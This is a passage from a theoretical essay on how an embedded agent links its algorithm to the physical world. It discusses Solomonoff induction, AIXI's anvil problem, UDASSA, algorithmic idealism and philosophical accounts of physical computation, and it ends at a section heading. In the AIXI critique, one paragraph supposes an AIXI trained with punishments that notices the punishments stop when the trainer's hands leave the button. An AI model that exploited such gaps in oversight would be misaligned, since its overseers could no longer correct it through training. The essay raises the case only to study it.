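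For Cai, B seems simpler in total, because it adds one exception to the bridge but needs three fewer clauses of physics. This count is crude, since clauses differ in length, but it shows that the prior does not always favour the simpler bridge.

A bit of bridge may deserve a different penalty from a bit of physics. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* lists the danger of getting the relative penalties wrong as one reason bridge hypotheses are awkward. If each bit of bridge counts as λ bits of physics, F's total penalty is 300 + 40λ and G's is 250 + 110λ, so the agent prefers F only when λ is above 5/7. An agent that penalized bridge bits 30% less than physics bits (λ = 0.7) would prefer G.

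Counting the bridge's length as well as the physics' does at least solve one problem. A short program can run every possible program in turn, a few steps at a time, so "the universe computes everything" is a very simple physics. If the bridge's length didn't count, this hypothesis would beat nearly all others, because some process in its output has exactly the agent's observations. Under the total-length prior, the bridge has to specify which of the countless processes it means. This takes about as many bits as describing an ordinary world and finding the agent there, so the longer bridge offsets the bits saved on the physics.

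### The bridge inside Solomonoff induction

A well-known theory of prediction already charges for both parts. Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is the method by which AIXI learns. It predicts a string of bits by considering every program for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every bit of its length, and each new observation eliminates the programs that printed something else. The weight of a string x is

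M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summing over programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), leaving aside a correction for programs that stop printing. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, about 1,000 bits of evidence are enough to bring it to the top.

If the string is the input from a robot's camera, a short program that prints it will probably have one part that simulates the physics of the robot's surroundings and another that finds the camera in the simulation and copies out its readings. The second part is a bridge hypothesis, although the definition doesn't mention worlds or bridges. The length of this part counts towards the program's total length. AIXI also feeds its own actions to the program, so the program needs a third part that writes each action into the simulated motor.

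This gives the agent an enormous range of bridge hypotheses without anyone having to list them. But the program only has to find where the inputs come in and where the outputs go. It doesn't have to identify the reasoner in between.

A preference for simpler programs is sometimes enough to produce the right behavior. Suppose a computable relative of AIXI has always lived beside a duplicate that moves exactly as it does. One program writes the agent's action into one motor and simulates the duplicate's reasoning separately. Another writes the action into both motors, and is much shorter because it doesn't have to contain the duplicate's algorithm. The agent would therefore come to treat both bodies as under its control. If its reward depended on what happened in both rooms of One Button Per Agent, it would not press the button, even without a view on whether the duplicate is an instance of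 it.

But Emmy has never seen the other room. If nothing in it affects her inputs, the shortest program that prints those inputs may leave the room out. Emmy cares about what happens there, but Solomonoff induction predicts only what she observes.

### Anvils and missing inputs

In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue with an imaginary AIXI defender called Xia, Bensinger argues that an agent like AIXI also fails to understand its own body. AIXI has the same limitation as Alice, who could not represent Everett wiping her memory or crushing her. In his standard example, AIXI drops an anvil on its head to find out what will happen.

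One of the repairs Xia proposes is to attach a scanner that reports the state of every transistor in the machine, so that AIXI can learn how its hardware correlates with its other inputs. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then predict the scanner's reports very well but still assume that damage to the transistors could not corrupt its memories. Another proposal is to train AIXI with small punishments whenever it approaches a cliff. AIXI might still suspect a large reward at the bottom, and it would notice that the punishments stop when the trainer's hands are away from the button.

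The repair most relevant to bridges is to let programs halt or print a special symbol for death. Bensinger replies that any program that reproduces the past and then prints DEATH forever is longer than some program that reproduces the past and carries on as before. If the clause "stop when the anvil lands" takes 30 bits, the hypothesis of death starts out about a billion times less probable than the same program without the clause. AIXI has never died, so it has no experience that could make up the difference. He compares AIXI to someone who has had several strange accidents with a toaster and must now estimate the probability that the next slice of toast will end the universe.

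Several readers thought Bensinger had overstated the case. One replied under his *Bridge Collapse* that an ordinary agent can evaluate its own destruction as a state in which it permanently loses the ability to gain reward. The same reader distinguished representing such a state from learning about it safely, a problem any learner faces if a single mistake can be fatal. Another pointed out, under *The Problem with AIXI*, that AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs loop forever without printing anything more. A third had talked with Hutter and reported his view that the anvil problem won't matter in practice, because the agent will watch itself through its camera, as a person watches her hand while writing, and will form a model of nearly all its hardware.

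The replies seem right about behaviour in many cases. An agent that runs on several machines could see one of them break, find that it no longer gets data from that location, and learn to protect the others. This example also came from a reader, and Bensinger's objection that AIXI has no experience of destruction applies less easily to it.

The replies are weaker on what happens when the last machine breaks. In the program that simulates the robot's world and copies out the camera's readings, the simulation can predict exactly how the anvil will flatten the camera, without an extra clause about death. The copying part then has nothing to copy, and what it does next depends on how it is written. One version reads the flattened metal as a string of zeros. Another searches forever for a working camera and prints nothing, which amounts to death. A third finds a similar camera on another robot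 and continues from there. All three print the same string while the camera works, so the agent can choose among them only by length. The shortest might well be the one that moves to another robot.

Bensinger wants a bridge hypothesis that specifies which physical states correspond to no experience. Humans form such beliefs by watching others. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he points out that he can see other people die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about a class of similar beings that includes him. AIXI can't reason this way because no environment it considers can contain another AIXI. Its computable version, AIXItl, has a similar limitation because it considers only programs shorter than itself. Neither agent can recognize a full copy of itself, which the button problems require.

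### UDASSA: weighting instances by how easy they are to find

In a world where two cameras have recorded the same string, one program can read the string from the left camera and another can read it from the right. Both programs contribute to the sum M(x), so Solomonoff induction already has something like self-locating uncertainty, with more weight on instances of the string that shorter programs can locate.

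Wei Dai, who also originated updateless decision theory, turned this into a general theory of how to weigh observers, and Paul Christiano later developed it. The name UDASSA combines "universal distribution", the prior that Solomonoff induction uses, with "absolute self-selection assumption", the assumption that one should reason as if one's present experience were a random draw from that distribution. An experience gets weight from every program that prints a description of it, and shorter programs contribute more. For an experience somewhere in a physical world, the program has to simulate the world and then locate the experience in it, so

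weight of an instance ≈ 2^−(length of physics + length of locator).

Suppose a locator for agent 1 in One Button Per Agent takes 40 bits and a locator for agent 2 takes 43. Emmy is then eight times as likely to be agent 1 as agent 2, so her credence p that she is agent 2 is 1/9 instead of 1/2. Under CDT, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 51/9, or about −4.7, so she doesn't press. She would press if agent 2's locator were at least 5.7 bits longer than agent 1's.

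Under the theory, being an instance is a matter of degree. The crude machine does roughly what the agent does, and something in its memory could be read as the observation o. A program that extracts o from the machine has to include corrections. If these take 30 bits, the machine gets about a billionth of the weight of a faithful copy in an equally accessible place. A rock read through a contrived code gets almost no weight, because the code would have to contain most of the computation.

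UDASSA also does not need an exact count of instances. In an example from Christiano, a computer two atoms thick simulates a person, and someone then splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, that keep running the same simulation. It is hard to believe that the split creates a second person, and hard to say when one computer becomes two. Under UDASSA, the thick computer already has about twice the weight of a thin one, because twice as many locations fall inside it, so locating it takes one bit less. The total weight is therefore about the same before and after the split.

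Numbering the instances gives a different result, because picking out one of 1,024 scattered copies takes about 10 bits. Each copy therefore gets about 1/1,024 of the weight a lone copy would have, and together they get about as much as the lone copy. So a world doesn't become much more probable just because it contains more copies, although it would under the self-indication assumption.

The weights can be strange, however. Suppose Sleeping Beauty wakes a million times with no memory of the earlier awakenings. A typical awakening, such as number 617,283, takes about 20 bits to specify, but the first takes only a few, and number 500,000 also takes relatively few. The weights therefore imply that when she wakes, Beauty should think she is much more likely to be at the first awakening or a round-numbered one than at a typical one, even though roundness has no obvious connection to where she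 is.

A defender can answer that some unevenness is unavoidable. If there are infinitely many copies of Beauty, no rule can give each copy the same positive probability, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. Some locations have to count for more than others, and ease of description is at least a general rule for deciding which. But this is an argument for *some* uneven weighting, and it gives little support for weighting by ease of description when the number of awakenings is finite.

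### Putting the universal agent inside its world

In a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, Yudkowsky argued that the problem lies in Solomonoff induction itself as well as in AIXI. Others have kept the universal prior and tried to make the agent part of the environment.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, embed the agent in its environment in two steps. They first define a space-embedded agent, which shares its computational storage with the environment, so the environment can modify the agent's code. They then define a space-time-embedded agent, whose computations are also all carried out by the environment. This agent is part of the environment and stops if the environment stops computing it, so the framework can represent an anvil destroying the agent.

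Orseau and Ring model the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes and reserve one tape for the agent. Yudkowsky did not think this removed the dualism between agent and environment. He objected that a formalism still treats the two as distinct even if it allows the environment to alter the agent.

For the BPB problem, the reserved tape matters more than the dualism. It marks which part of the system is the agent, so an analyst can ask how well different programs would do if written there. An agent inside the system has no such label. If its program also appeared on another tape, the framework would give it no way to decide whether to regard that tape as itself too. This may not matter to a designer installing a program on a known computer, who can see where the program is going.

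Hutter returned to the subject in 2025, when he and Cole Wyeth studied a version of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as a single sequence drawn from the universal distribution. They proved that some of the failures people had attributed to AIXI do occur in this framework. That same year, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, developed agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations and so have to be uncertain about themselves. Such an agent can learn that other agents run similar algorithms, which makes new forms of cooperation possible.

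Self-prediction gives the agent evidence that ordinary AIXI lacks. If its own choices and a neighbour's choices have followed the same pattern, a program that generates both from one rule will be shorter than a program with two separate rules. EDT relies on a similar correlation in One Button Per Agent. But the agent's actions still enter the sequence as actions, in a position the designer has marked for them, so the agent never has to find them among particles.

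### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller rejects the assumption that an agent has a location to find. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) proposes that the foundations of physics should start by asking what one should believe one will experience next, rather than what is the case in the world. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) sets out the current version of this proposal. The paper is an adversarial collaboration in which the philosopher Kelvin McQueen argues against Müller, defending the ordinary view that there is an external physical world.

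The theory has two postulates. The first is that everything about a person at a given moment is contained in a "self state", an abstract pattern from a countably infinite set. Your self state includes your experiences and your memories, including unconscious ones, but not the craters on the far side of the Moon unless you have seen a picture of them. A self state need not be conscious, since a patient under anaesthesia also has one. In the paper's words, "You are an unembedded pattern." Many philosophers would agree that a person is a pattern but, unlike Müller, they would add that the pattern exists in a particular brain in a particular part of the universe.

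The second postulate is that one self state follows another at random, with the chances that a universal method of induction would assign. The simplest version of the theory, which Müller calls the bit model, represents self states as strings of bits. If your state is x, your next state is x0 or x1, and the chance that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is the same kind of program-length weighting that Solomonoff induction uses. Müller regards this version as preliminary, because a string that only ever grows represents an agent that never forgets anything.

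The formula resembles Solomonoff induction but has a different meaning. Solomonoff induction is a rule for what an agent should believe about inputs that some world produces. In algorithmic idealism, P(b | x) is an objective chance that applies to the pattern, whether or not the pattern could calculate anything. The theory derives the world from these chances. If a long self state is easiest to compress by describing a planet and some physical laws, its successors will tend to continue as if it were on that planet. McQueen and Müller report that self states often come to behave as if they were part of a larger computable process.

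The main application of Müller's theory is to cases where counting copies gives absurd answers. Suppose the universe is so large that random fluctuations produce vast numbers of short-lived brains, called Boltzmann brains, in exactly your present state. If you are equally likely to be any of the processes in that state, you should expect to dissolve in the next moment. To avoid this conclusion, someone who accepts bridges has to argue that the fluctuations are not instances of you or that they deserve little weight. Müller's theory uses only the pattern, not the number of copies, and an orderly continuation of an orderly past is easier to compress than sudden chaos. McQueen disputes both this solution and the coherence of the framework behind it.

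Algorithmic idealism removes the prediction question from the BPB problem. It doesn't place the pattern in a world, so prediction needs no bridge. But the question about choice remains. The bit model gives the chances of Emmy's next states, but it has no separate term for her acts. Emmy also wants to avoid the loss of 50 units in a room she may never see. To evaluate the button, she would have to recover an approximate world from her self state, find agent 2 in it, and decide how her choice bears on what agent 2 does, which again requires a bridge.

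### The choice of description language

All these proposals measure length in some language, and the choice of language can change the ranking. Suppose a second language has a short name for something that G's bridge uses, which shortens the bridge from 110 bits to 60 and leaves all the other lengths the same. G's total falls to 310 bits, against 340 for F. The odds shift from a million to one in favor of F to a billion to one in favor of G.

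The usual defence is a theorem about universal languages. For any two of them, a fixed program can translate from one to the other, so the length of the shortest description of anything differs between them by at most a constant, which doesn't grow with the amount of data. Agents that start with different languages will therefore make similar predictions once they have seen enough data.

This works well for Cai. A language might favour A over B by 100 bits, but if Cai sees magenta to the west at step 5, that refutes A and the 100 bits no longer matter. It works less well for Emmy, because her two candidate bridges agree on everything she will ever see. No evidence can outweigh the constant, so her initial choice of language permanently decides between them. The constant can also be much larger than the difference in bits that determines a decision. In One Button Per Agent, less than six bits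 separate pressing from not pressing, while a translator between two ordinary programming languages can easily take thousands.

Müller handles this by restricting what the theory claims. McQueen and Müller count a statement as a statistical prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, provided one uses the same machine throughout. They also require that predictions not depend on how one encodes self states as bit strings, and they compare choosing an encoding to choosing coordinates in general relativity. These restrictions are reasonable for a theory of physics, which can rely on long-run regularities. But Emmy has to decide about one button on one occasion, and the probability she needs generally depends on the machine.

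She could choose the most natural language, but if natural means simple, she needs a language in which to measure the simplicity of languages. Choosing a language whose basic terms match the physics of her world would shorten some descriptions of matter, but it wouldn't determine how much of a computation a piece of matter must carry out to count as her.

Ranking bridges by simplicity also does not explain what would make one of them true. When Cai wonders whether the northern tile is black or grey, the tile has one shade or the other, and simplicity is a fallible guide to which. For bridges, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* says that one has to hope it makes sense to talk of a correct rule. Someone who uses UDASSA may not need a correct rule, because she can treat the weights as measuring how much each process should count in her decisions, as utilities do for outcomes. Anyone who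 instead thinks that agent 2 either is or isn't an instance of Emmy needs an account of what it takes for a physical process to run an algorithm, which description length does not provide.

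## When a physical process implements an algorithm

Oesterheld doubts that there is a fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process implements, and mathematics does not supply a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the mathematical theory of computation deals with abstract machines and leaves open how they relate to actual computers and brains. Philosophers took up this question mainly to find out whether a mind could be a computation, but an answer would also give an embedded agent a way to connect hardware to the algorithm it runs.

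Under the simple mapping account, the most obvious one, a physical process implements an algorithm if their states can be paired so that the process goes through its states in the same order as the algorithm goes through the paired ones. This condition is too weak if, as seems to be the case, a suitable pairing can make almost anything implement almost anything.

### Rocks, walls and buckets of water

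Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, traces the first argument of this kind to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organization of a human being if one sorts its states in the right way. In 1988 Hilary Putnam developed the idea into a theorem and used it against the view, which he had once championed, that mental states are computational states. In 1990 John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall matches the structure of the word processor WordStar, and that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

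Putnam's theorem concerns finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state follows which. Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other. If it starts in A, its first four states are ABAB. Now suppose a rock's complete physical states at noon and at each of the next three minutes are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. No two of these are exactly alike, because light and gravity from the rock's changing surroundings constantly act on it. We can count the rock as being in A when it is in p₁ or p₃, and in B when it is in p₂ or p₄. The rock then goes through ABAB, so on the simple mapping account it runs the automaton.

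The same four states also implement other automata. If p₁ and p₄ count as A, p₂ as B and p₃ as C, the rock goes through the sequence ABCA, which implements a cycle of three states. This method works for any automaton that takes no input and any system that never repeats a state.

If this were all that implementation required, Emmy could not learn anything. Her algorithm stores what she has observed, so for any observation o, one of the automata that a rock would run is Emmy having just observed o. Every world with a rock in it would then contain a process observing o, and no observation could rule out any of these worlds. In One Button Per World, she could never exclude the world where pressing the button destroys 50 units.

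### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts the grouping of the rock's states but rejects the conclusion. Some critics complain that "p₁ or p₃" is not a natural physical state, but Chalmers does not rely on this, because nobody has drawn an objective line between natural and unnatural states. He objects that the automaton's rule applies beyond a single afternoon. "A leads to B" means that whenever the system is in A, however it got there, it will go to B.

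The rock went from p₁ to p₂ in that day's weather. If a cloud had covered the sun just after noon, the rock would have gone from p₁ to a fifth state that belongs to neither group. So the argument fails at its last step, from "the rock went through ABAB" to "the rock runs the automaton". Putnam argued that p₁ and the surrounding conditions together determine p₂. Chalmers replies that Putnam's argument uses the conditions during the second minute as well as the first, and that fixing the second minute's conditions comes close to assuming the result.

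The grouping also fails to account for automaton states that the run never reaches. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other but can't be reached from A. The grouping gives C no physical counterpart. To implement the whole automaton, the rock would need some state that counts as C and that *would* lead to D if the rock were in it. A list of four past states records only one run, which many different machines could have produced.

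Chalmers then shows that Putnam could easily repair the construction by adding to the rock a clock that ticks in all conditions and a dial that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, successive ticks count as A, B, A, B, and with the dial at 2, they count as C, D, C, D. Every transition in the rule now holds reliably, including those that never occur. Anything that contains a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, although real clocks eventually stop. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each only follows a fixed sequence of states once started.

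Adding inputs to the automaton rules out a watch, which ignores them, but not an object that records them all. Such an object is in a different state after every possible history, so someone can group its states to match any automaton that produces the same outputs. Chalmers imagines one machine that always outputs zero, and another that works out whether its input is a prime number and then outputs zero anyway. If the first machine has a dial and a log of its inputs, then by this standard it also runs the primality test. Similarly, a device that always presses its button could count as having weighed up the decision exactly as Emmy does, if she would press it too.

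His solution is to describe the algorithm in more detail. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of substates. A physical system implements the automaton only if each item on the list has its own region of the system and the rule holds for every combination of items.

The rock example shows how much this adds. Suppose the automaton has two cells that swap their contents at each step, with A = (0, 1) and B = (1, 0). It still goes through ABAB, but the left half of the rock now has to store the first cell and the right half the second. The rule also covers (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the swap leaves unchanged. If someone could put the left half into its condition at p₁ and the right half into its condition at p₂, the rock would be in (0, 0) and would have to stay there. We have no reason to think it would. With two cells, the rock has to follow the rule for only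 four combinations, but with 300 cells there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Contrived implementations remain possible in principle, but each part of the object would have to record the previous state of every part. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers thinks that even these should not count as implementations. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the exact condition open.

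His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory keeps the same variable in different places at different times, and it surely still runs its program. But allowing variables to move revives the triviality arguments. Shagrir recounts that the philosopher Jack Copeland proved a version of Searle's claim about the wall by letting the machine's registers occupy different parts of the wall at different times.

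### Do the unvisited states matter?

Some philosophers deny that transitions that never happen matter. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that one could block a connection that sits idle throughout a run. This changes nothing that actually happens, but it makes some of the required "would" statements false, so by Chalmers's standard the system no longer runs the program. It is hard to believe that blocking the connection would change any experience the system was having. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a limited time any open system goes through the states of a given program on a given input. He thinks this is enough to undermine computational accounts of experience.

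Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends the simple mapping account. He notes that no physical device gets all the counterfactuals right. A pocket calculator limited to six digits cannot add a million and a million, and no machine can add numbers too large to fit in the universe. Since every real implementation fails somewhere, he sees no principled way to set how many untried inputs a process must be able to handle. He also imagines someone who follows each instruction of a program only if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands heads every time, the person has carried out the computation, although nothing made this outcome reliable. He therefore distinguishes performing a computation, which takes one correct run, from instantiating a whole formalism, which no device does completely.

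This distinction matters for the BPB problem because an agent has two reasons to identify its instances. When Emmy wonders where in the world she might be, a process that faithfully runs her algorithm once may be enough to count, if Maudlin is right that idle machinery makes no difference to experience. When she deliberates, she considers what would happen if her algorithm produced a different output, and a process that can only replay one run provides no basis for answering that. She may therefore need a looser standard for updating on what she sees than for working out what she controls. Using two standards is also risky, because Conitzer's sure-loss argument against EDT relied on an agent that counted different processes as its own instances for these two purposes.

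### When the mapping does the computing

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, offers a way to exclude the rock without counterfactuals, by asking how anyone would use such an object as a computer. His example is a waterfall whose physics turns each of n starting states s₁, …, sₙ into a different final state. For any rearrangement σ of the numbers from 1 to n, we can label each starting state sᵢ with i and the state it turns into with σ(i). The waterfall then "computes" σ, which might pair chess positions with good moves.

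To play chess with a waterfall this way, someone would have to translate a position into a state of the water and the final state back into a move. The labels for the final states come from σ, so whoever does the translating has already worked out the good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that uses about the same time and memory without consulting it. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whoever is looking at it.

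Complexity theorists had already met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is among the hardest if every other problem in P can be translated into it. If the translator can run for polynomial time, however, it can solve the other problem itself, so every problem in P would qualify. Theorists therefore limit the translator, for instance to memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that a claim of equivalence between two computations has content only if the translation is too weak to solve either problem alone.

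The rock fails this test as well. The list that assigns p₁ and p₃ to A, and p₂ and p₄ to B, already contains the whole sequence ABAB, so nobody learns anything more by looking at the rock. Schweizer would still call it an implementation, but he agrees that it is useless. He would classify implementations as useful or useless rather than true or false.

The test is harder to apply to a single decision, because it compares whole families of problems that grow without limit. Even a very weak translator can contain a small table with the answer to any one question. Aaronson discusses a related difficulty about chess. Perfect play is provably intractable on boards of arbitrary size, but on the ordinary board it takes a constant number of steps, around 10⁶⁰. He answers that statements about growing families usually explain particular cases well, even though they do not strictly apply to them. Emmy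 could apply this idea by asking how a process would handle many decision problems, rather than just the one with the button.

He also grants that the test assumes a reasonable way of encoding inputs and outputs. This causes no problem in the waterfall case, because the encoding that makes the water play chess is absurd, but in other cases two encodings can be equally reasonable.

### One gate, two functions

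Some electronic gates have a high output only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually let high stand for 1 and low for 0, but the reverse works just as well.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

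On the first labelling, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. On the second, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The four rows cover everything the gate can do, so both labellings respect every counterfactual. Both also pass Aaronson's test, since swapping 0 and 1 takes almost no computing power. Choosing the simpler labelling doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Schweizer uses the same swap to argue that causal and counterfactual facts cannot determine which computation a device performs.

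This ambiguity is much milder than Putnam's. There are 16 possible functions from two bits to one, and the gate computes only two of them if all three wires use the same labelling. If each wire may have its own, the eight possible labellings give eight functions, but none of these is "exactly one input is 1". So Chalmers-style conditions rule out most algorithms for most objects, but still leave more than one.

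Shagrir builds cases in which the readings differ by more than a swap of names. One of his gates works with three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium counts as 1 too. He combines it with a second, similar gate into a circuit that adds two binary digits if only high counts as 1, and computes OR twice if medium does too. When both inputs are high, the circuit's outputs are high and medium, which read as 10 (binary for two) on the first grouping and as 11 on the second.

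Such differences rarely cancel out in large circuits. Shagrir reports that Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf, who call the phenomenon the indeterminacy of computation, proved that with five or more dual gates, the two readings have almost no chance of giving equivalent functions.

Another of his gates has a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if either is low, and a medium output otherwise. It computes AND on both groupings. If both inputs are medium, the output is medium too, so the gate has turned two 0s into a 0 on one grouping and two 1s into a 1 on the other. An agent built this way could know every voltage inside itself, and know that it computes AND, without being able to tell which bits it has observed. It needs to know the bits to update on its observation.

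The ambiguity can also make it unclear whether two agents with identical internals run the same algorithm. Suppose that in One Button Per Agent the decision-maker in each room is the two-level gate from the table, and that its inputs carry the results of two safety tests. In room 1, a high input means that a test was passed, and a high output presses the button. In room 2 the wiring is reversed, so a low input means that a test was passed, and a low output presses the button. The gate in room 1 therefore presses only if both tests were passed, while the gate in room 2 presses if at least one was. If each gate receives one high input and one low input, both produce a low output, but only the gate in room 2 presses its button. Whether the second gate is an instance of the first one's algorithm depends on whether the algorithm includes the wiring. William MacAskill later used an example with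 two calculators to raise this kind of ambiguity as an objection to functional decision theory.

### Four accounts of what settles it

On a causal mapping account like Chalmers's, the gate computes both functions, and this isn't a problem. He accepts that most systems implement several automata, and says the notion of implementation would be empty only if every system implemented every automaton. To apply his account to a process, Emmy would need to know how its parts would behave in every combination of states, and she would need her own algorithm written as an automaton. She could then determine whether the process implements that automaton, and the answer wouldn't depend on her point of view.

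Emmy would still have to choose the automaton. Chalmers expects the brain to implement many automata, depending on which part one looks at and in how much detail. Since one computer might run two minds at once, he suggests ascribing mental properties to a pair of a system and an automaton instead of to the system alone. If Emmy describes herself neuron by neuron, she may have no instances outside her own head. But if she describes herself as "whatever presses when the expected value is positive", she has instances in any machine that follows that rule. The number of instances therefore depends on the level of description, which the causal account does not determine.

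Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account adds a requirement of purpose. A system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule that does not depend on what the inputs and outputs are physically made of. This excludes the rock, which has no function, and the stomach, whose function is to digest. A gate that handles the carry in an adding circuit could then count as an AND gate because of its role in the circuit. Other mechanists, such as Joe Dewhurst, would say that the gate only turns voltages into voltages, and that calling it AND or OR is an extra interpretation. This removes the ambiguity between AND and OR, but only by describing the gate less specifically.

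Emmy would then have to know what her parts are for, and her algorithm would be at the level where they have that function. Shagrir notes that an artefact's function depends on the goals of those who designed or use it. If Emmy is an artefact, the only particles in a complete list of positions that reveal her parts' function might be those in some engineers' brains. To infer the engineers' goals from those particles, she would need a bridge between the particles and the engineers' minds.

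Shagrir defends a semantic account, on which what a system's states represent determines which function it computes. He reasons that the three-level gate implements both AND and OR, yet people classify it as an AND gate in some settings and an OR gate in others, so something besides implementation must determine the function. If low and medium both represent zero and high represents one, the gate computes AND. A sensor moved from a visual task to an auditory one could start computing a different function even though nothing inside it had changed. He adds that the computation would stay the same if the digits 0 and 1 came to stand for apples and oranges instead of numbers, because the physical states would still fall into the same groups.

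On this account, Emmy would have to know what her physical states represent in order to find her algorithm, but a bridge hypothesis is supposed to tell her much of what they represent. Piccinini raised a parallel objection to theories of the mind that explain content by computation and computation by content. Shagrir answers that this circularity is harmless if content can also be explained in non-mental terms, for instance by the information a state carries about its surroundings. Emmy could then trace her inputs to the lamps and buttons they respond to, and her algorithm would lie at whatever level has states with content. But whether a process is an instance of her would depend partly on things outside it, and it is not obvious what a simulation's states represent when its "lamp" is an entry in the predictor's files.

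The robust mapping account, the most recent of the four, comes from Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). It returns to mappings and adds a constraint from physical information theory. As a process unfolds, its physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states they map onto. The rock seems to violate this, because p₃ reveals that the run is at its third step, while the computational state A could also occur at the first.

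The constraint allows both the AND and the OR reading of the two-level gate, because high and low voltages carry exactly as much information as 1 and 0, whichever way they are labelled. If the constraint covers what outputs reveal about inputs, however, it excludes both readings of Shagrir's three-level gate. When only high counts as 1, a low output shows that both inputs were 0, whereas the computational output 0 shows only that they were not both 1. An observer therefore learns more about the computation from the voltage than from the bit. The same problem arises when only low counts as 0, because a high output then shows that both inputs were 1, whereas the computational output 1 shows only that at least one of them was.

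To use the account, Emmy would need the full dynamics of a process and a candidate algorithm to test against them. Several candidates at different levels might pass. She would also want to apply the same standard to brains and chips, to know whether a silicon copy could be her. One commentator at an online symposium on the book complained that the book uses the robust mapping account for artefacts but the mechanistic account for brains.

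Another contribution to the symposium, Marcin Miłkowski's *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, questions the requirement that computation be medium-independent. Miłkowski argues that medium-independent properties occur at every scale in physics, so having them does not make computation special. If he is right, medium independence lets a brain and a chip share an algorithm, but it does not help identify which of their many shared patterns is the algorithm.

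### Interpretations in degrees

Brian Tomasik, whose essay on the subject Oesterheld recommends, holds that whether a physical system runs an algorithm is a matter of degree. On this view, many interpretations apply to the same system, some much better than others, and the gate is equally an AND gate and an OR gate. Schweizer comes close to this view when he says that there is no proper yes-or-no answer to whether a device implements a formalism.

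Degrees suit cases like the crude machine that does roughly what Emmy does, since she no longer has to decide how rough is too rough. Suppose agent 2 in One Button Per Agent is an instance of her to degree d, while agent 1 is one fully. If she divides her credence in proportion, she gives probability d/(1 + d) to being agent 2. Under CDT, pressing is then worth

1 − 51d/(1 + d),

which is positive if d is below 1/50. Being 3% an instance therefore differs from having a 3% chance of being one. A CDT agent with a credence of 3% that agent 2 is fully an instance still presses, since her threshold was about 3.9%, but with a degree of 3% she does not. The difference disappears under the self-indication assumption, which puts both thresholds at 2%.

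Measuring the degree is harder. One could use the share of state transitions that a process gets right. If the crude machine matches Emmy in 97 cases out of 100, d is 0.97 and she leaves the button alone. If she instead uses description length, as UDASSA does, d may again be about a billionth for the same machine, and she presses the button. Both measures are reasonable, so treating implementation as a matter of degree removes the sharp boundary but still requires choosing a measure.

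### Is the correct decision theory relative?

One reader took Oesterheld's doubt to imply that no decision theory can be objectively correct. The reader argued that if no fact settles whether a process runs an algorithm, no fact settles whether there are any agents either. The reader added that one could accept this by treating decision theory as something people want to do rather than as a set of facts.

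A reader replied to Oesterheld's comparison of decision theories to priors, axioms and ultimate goals by distinguishing justification from truth. The reader argued that a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, but its stopping point can still be right or wrong, depending on reality. The reader gave three examples. First, the principle that no statement is both true and false in the same sense can't be proved without relying on it, but it may still be objectively correct. Second, someone with no reason to favour any of three possibilities should give each a probability of 1/3. Third, continued existence is an objective goal, because whatever exists tends to go on existing.

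The first example shows that something can be true without anyone being able to justify it. The second is weaker, because someone must specify the three possibilities before applying the rule. If Emmy knows of two processes and wonders about a third, whether she should divide her credence by two or by three depends on whether the third is an instance of her. The example about existence moves from what things tend to do to what they should aim at, but gives no reason for the move.

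Oesterheld's doubt is also too broad. "This gate computes AND if high means 1" is objectively true, and anyone can test it by trying the four combinations of inputs. The same kind of claim about a brain would take far longer to test. Nobody knows how to test the claim without the condition "if high means 1", or the claim that an agent made of such gates should identify with AND rather than OR.

So the relativity affects a decision theory's inputs more than the theory itself. Two CDT agents who describe themselves at different levels may choose differently in One Button Per Agent even if both apply CDT correctly. This is weaker than the reader's conclusion that no decision theory could be correct.

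## Identifying the agent by matching outputs

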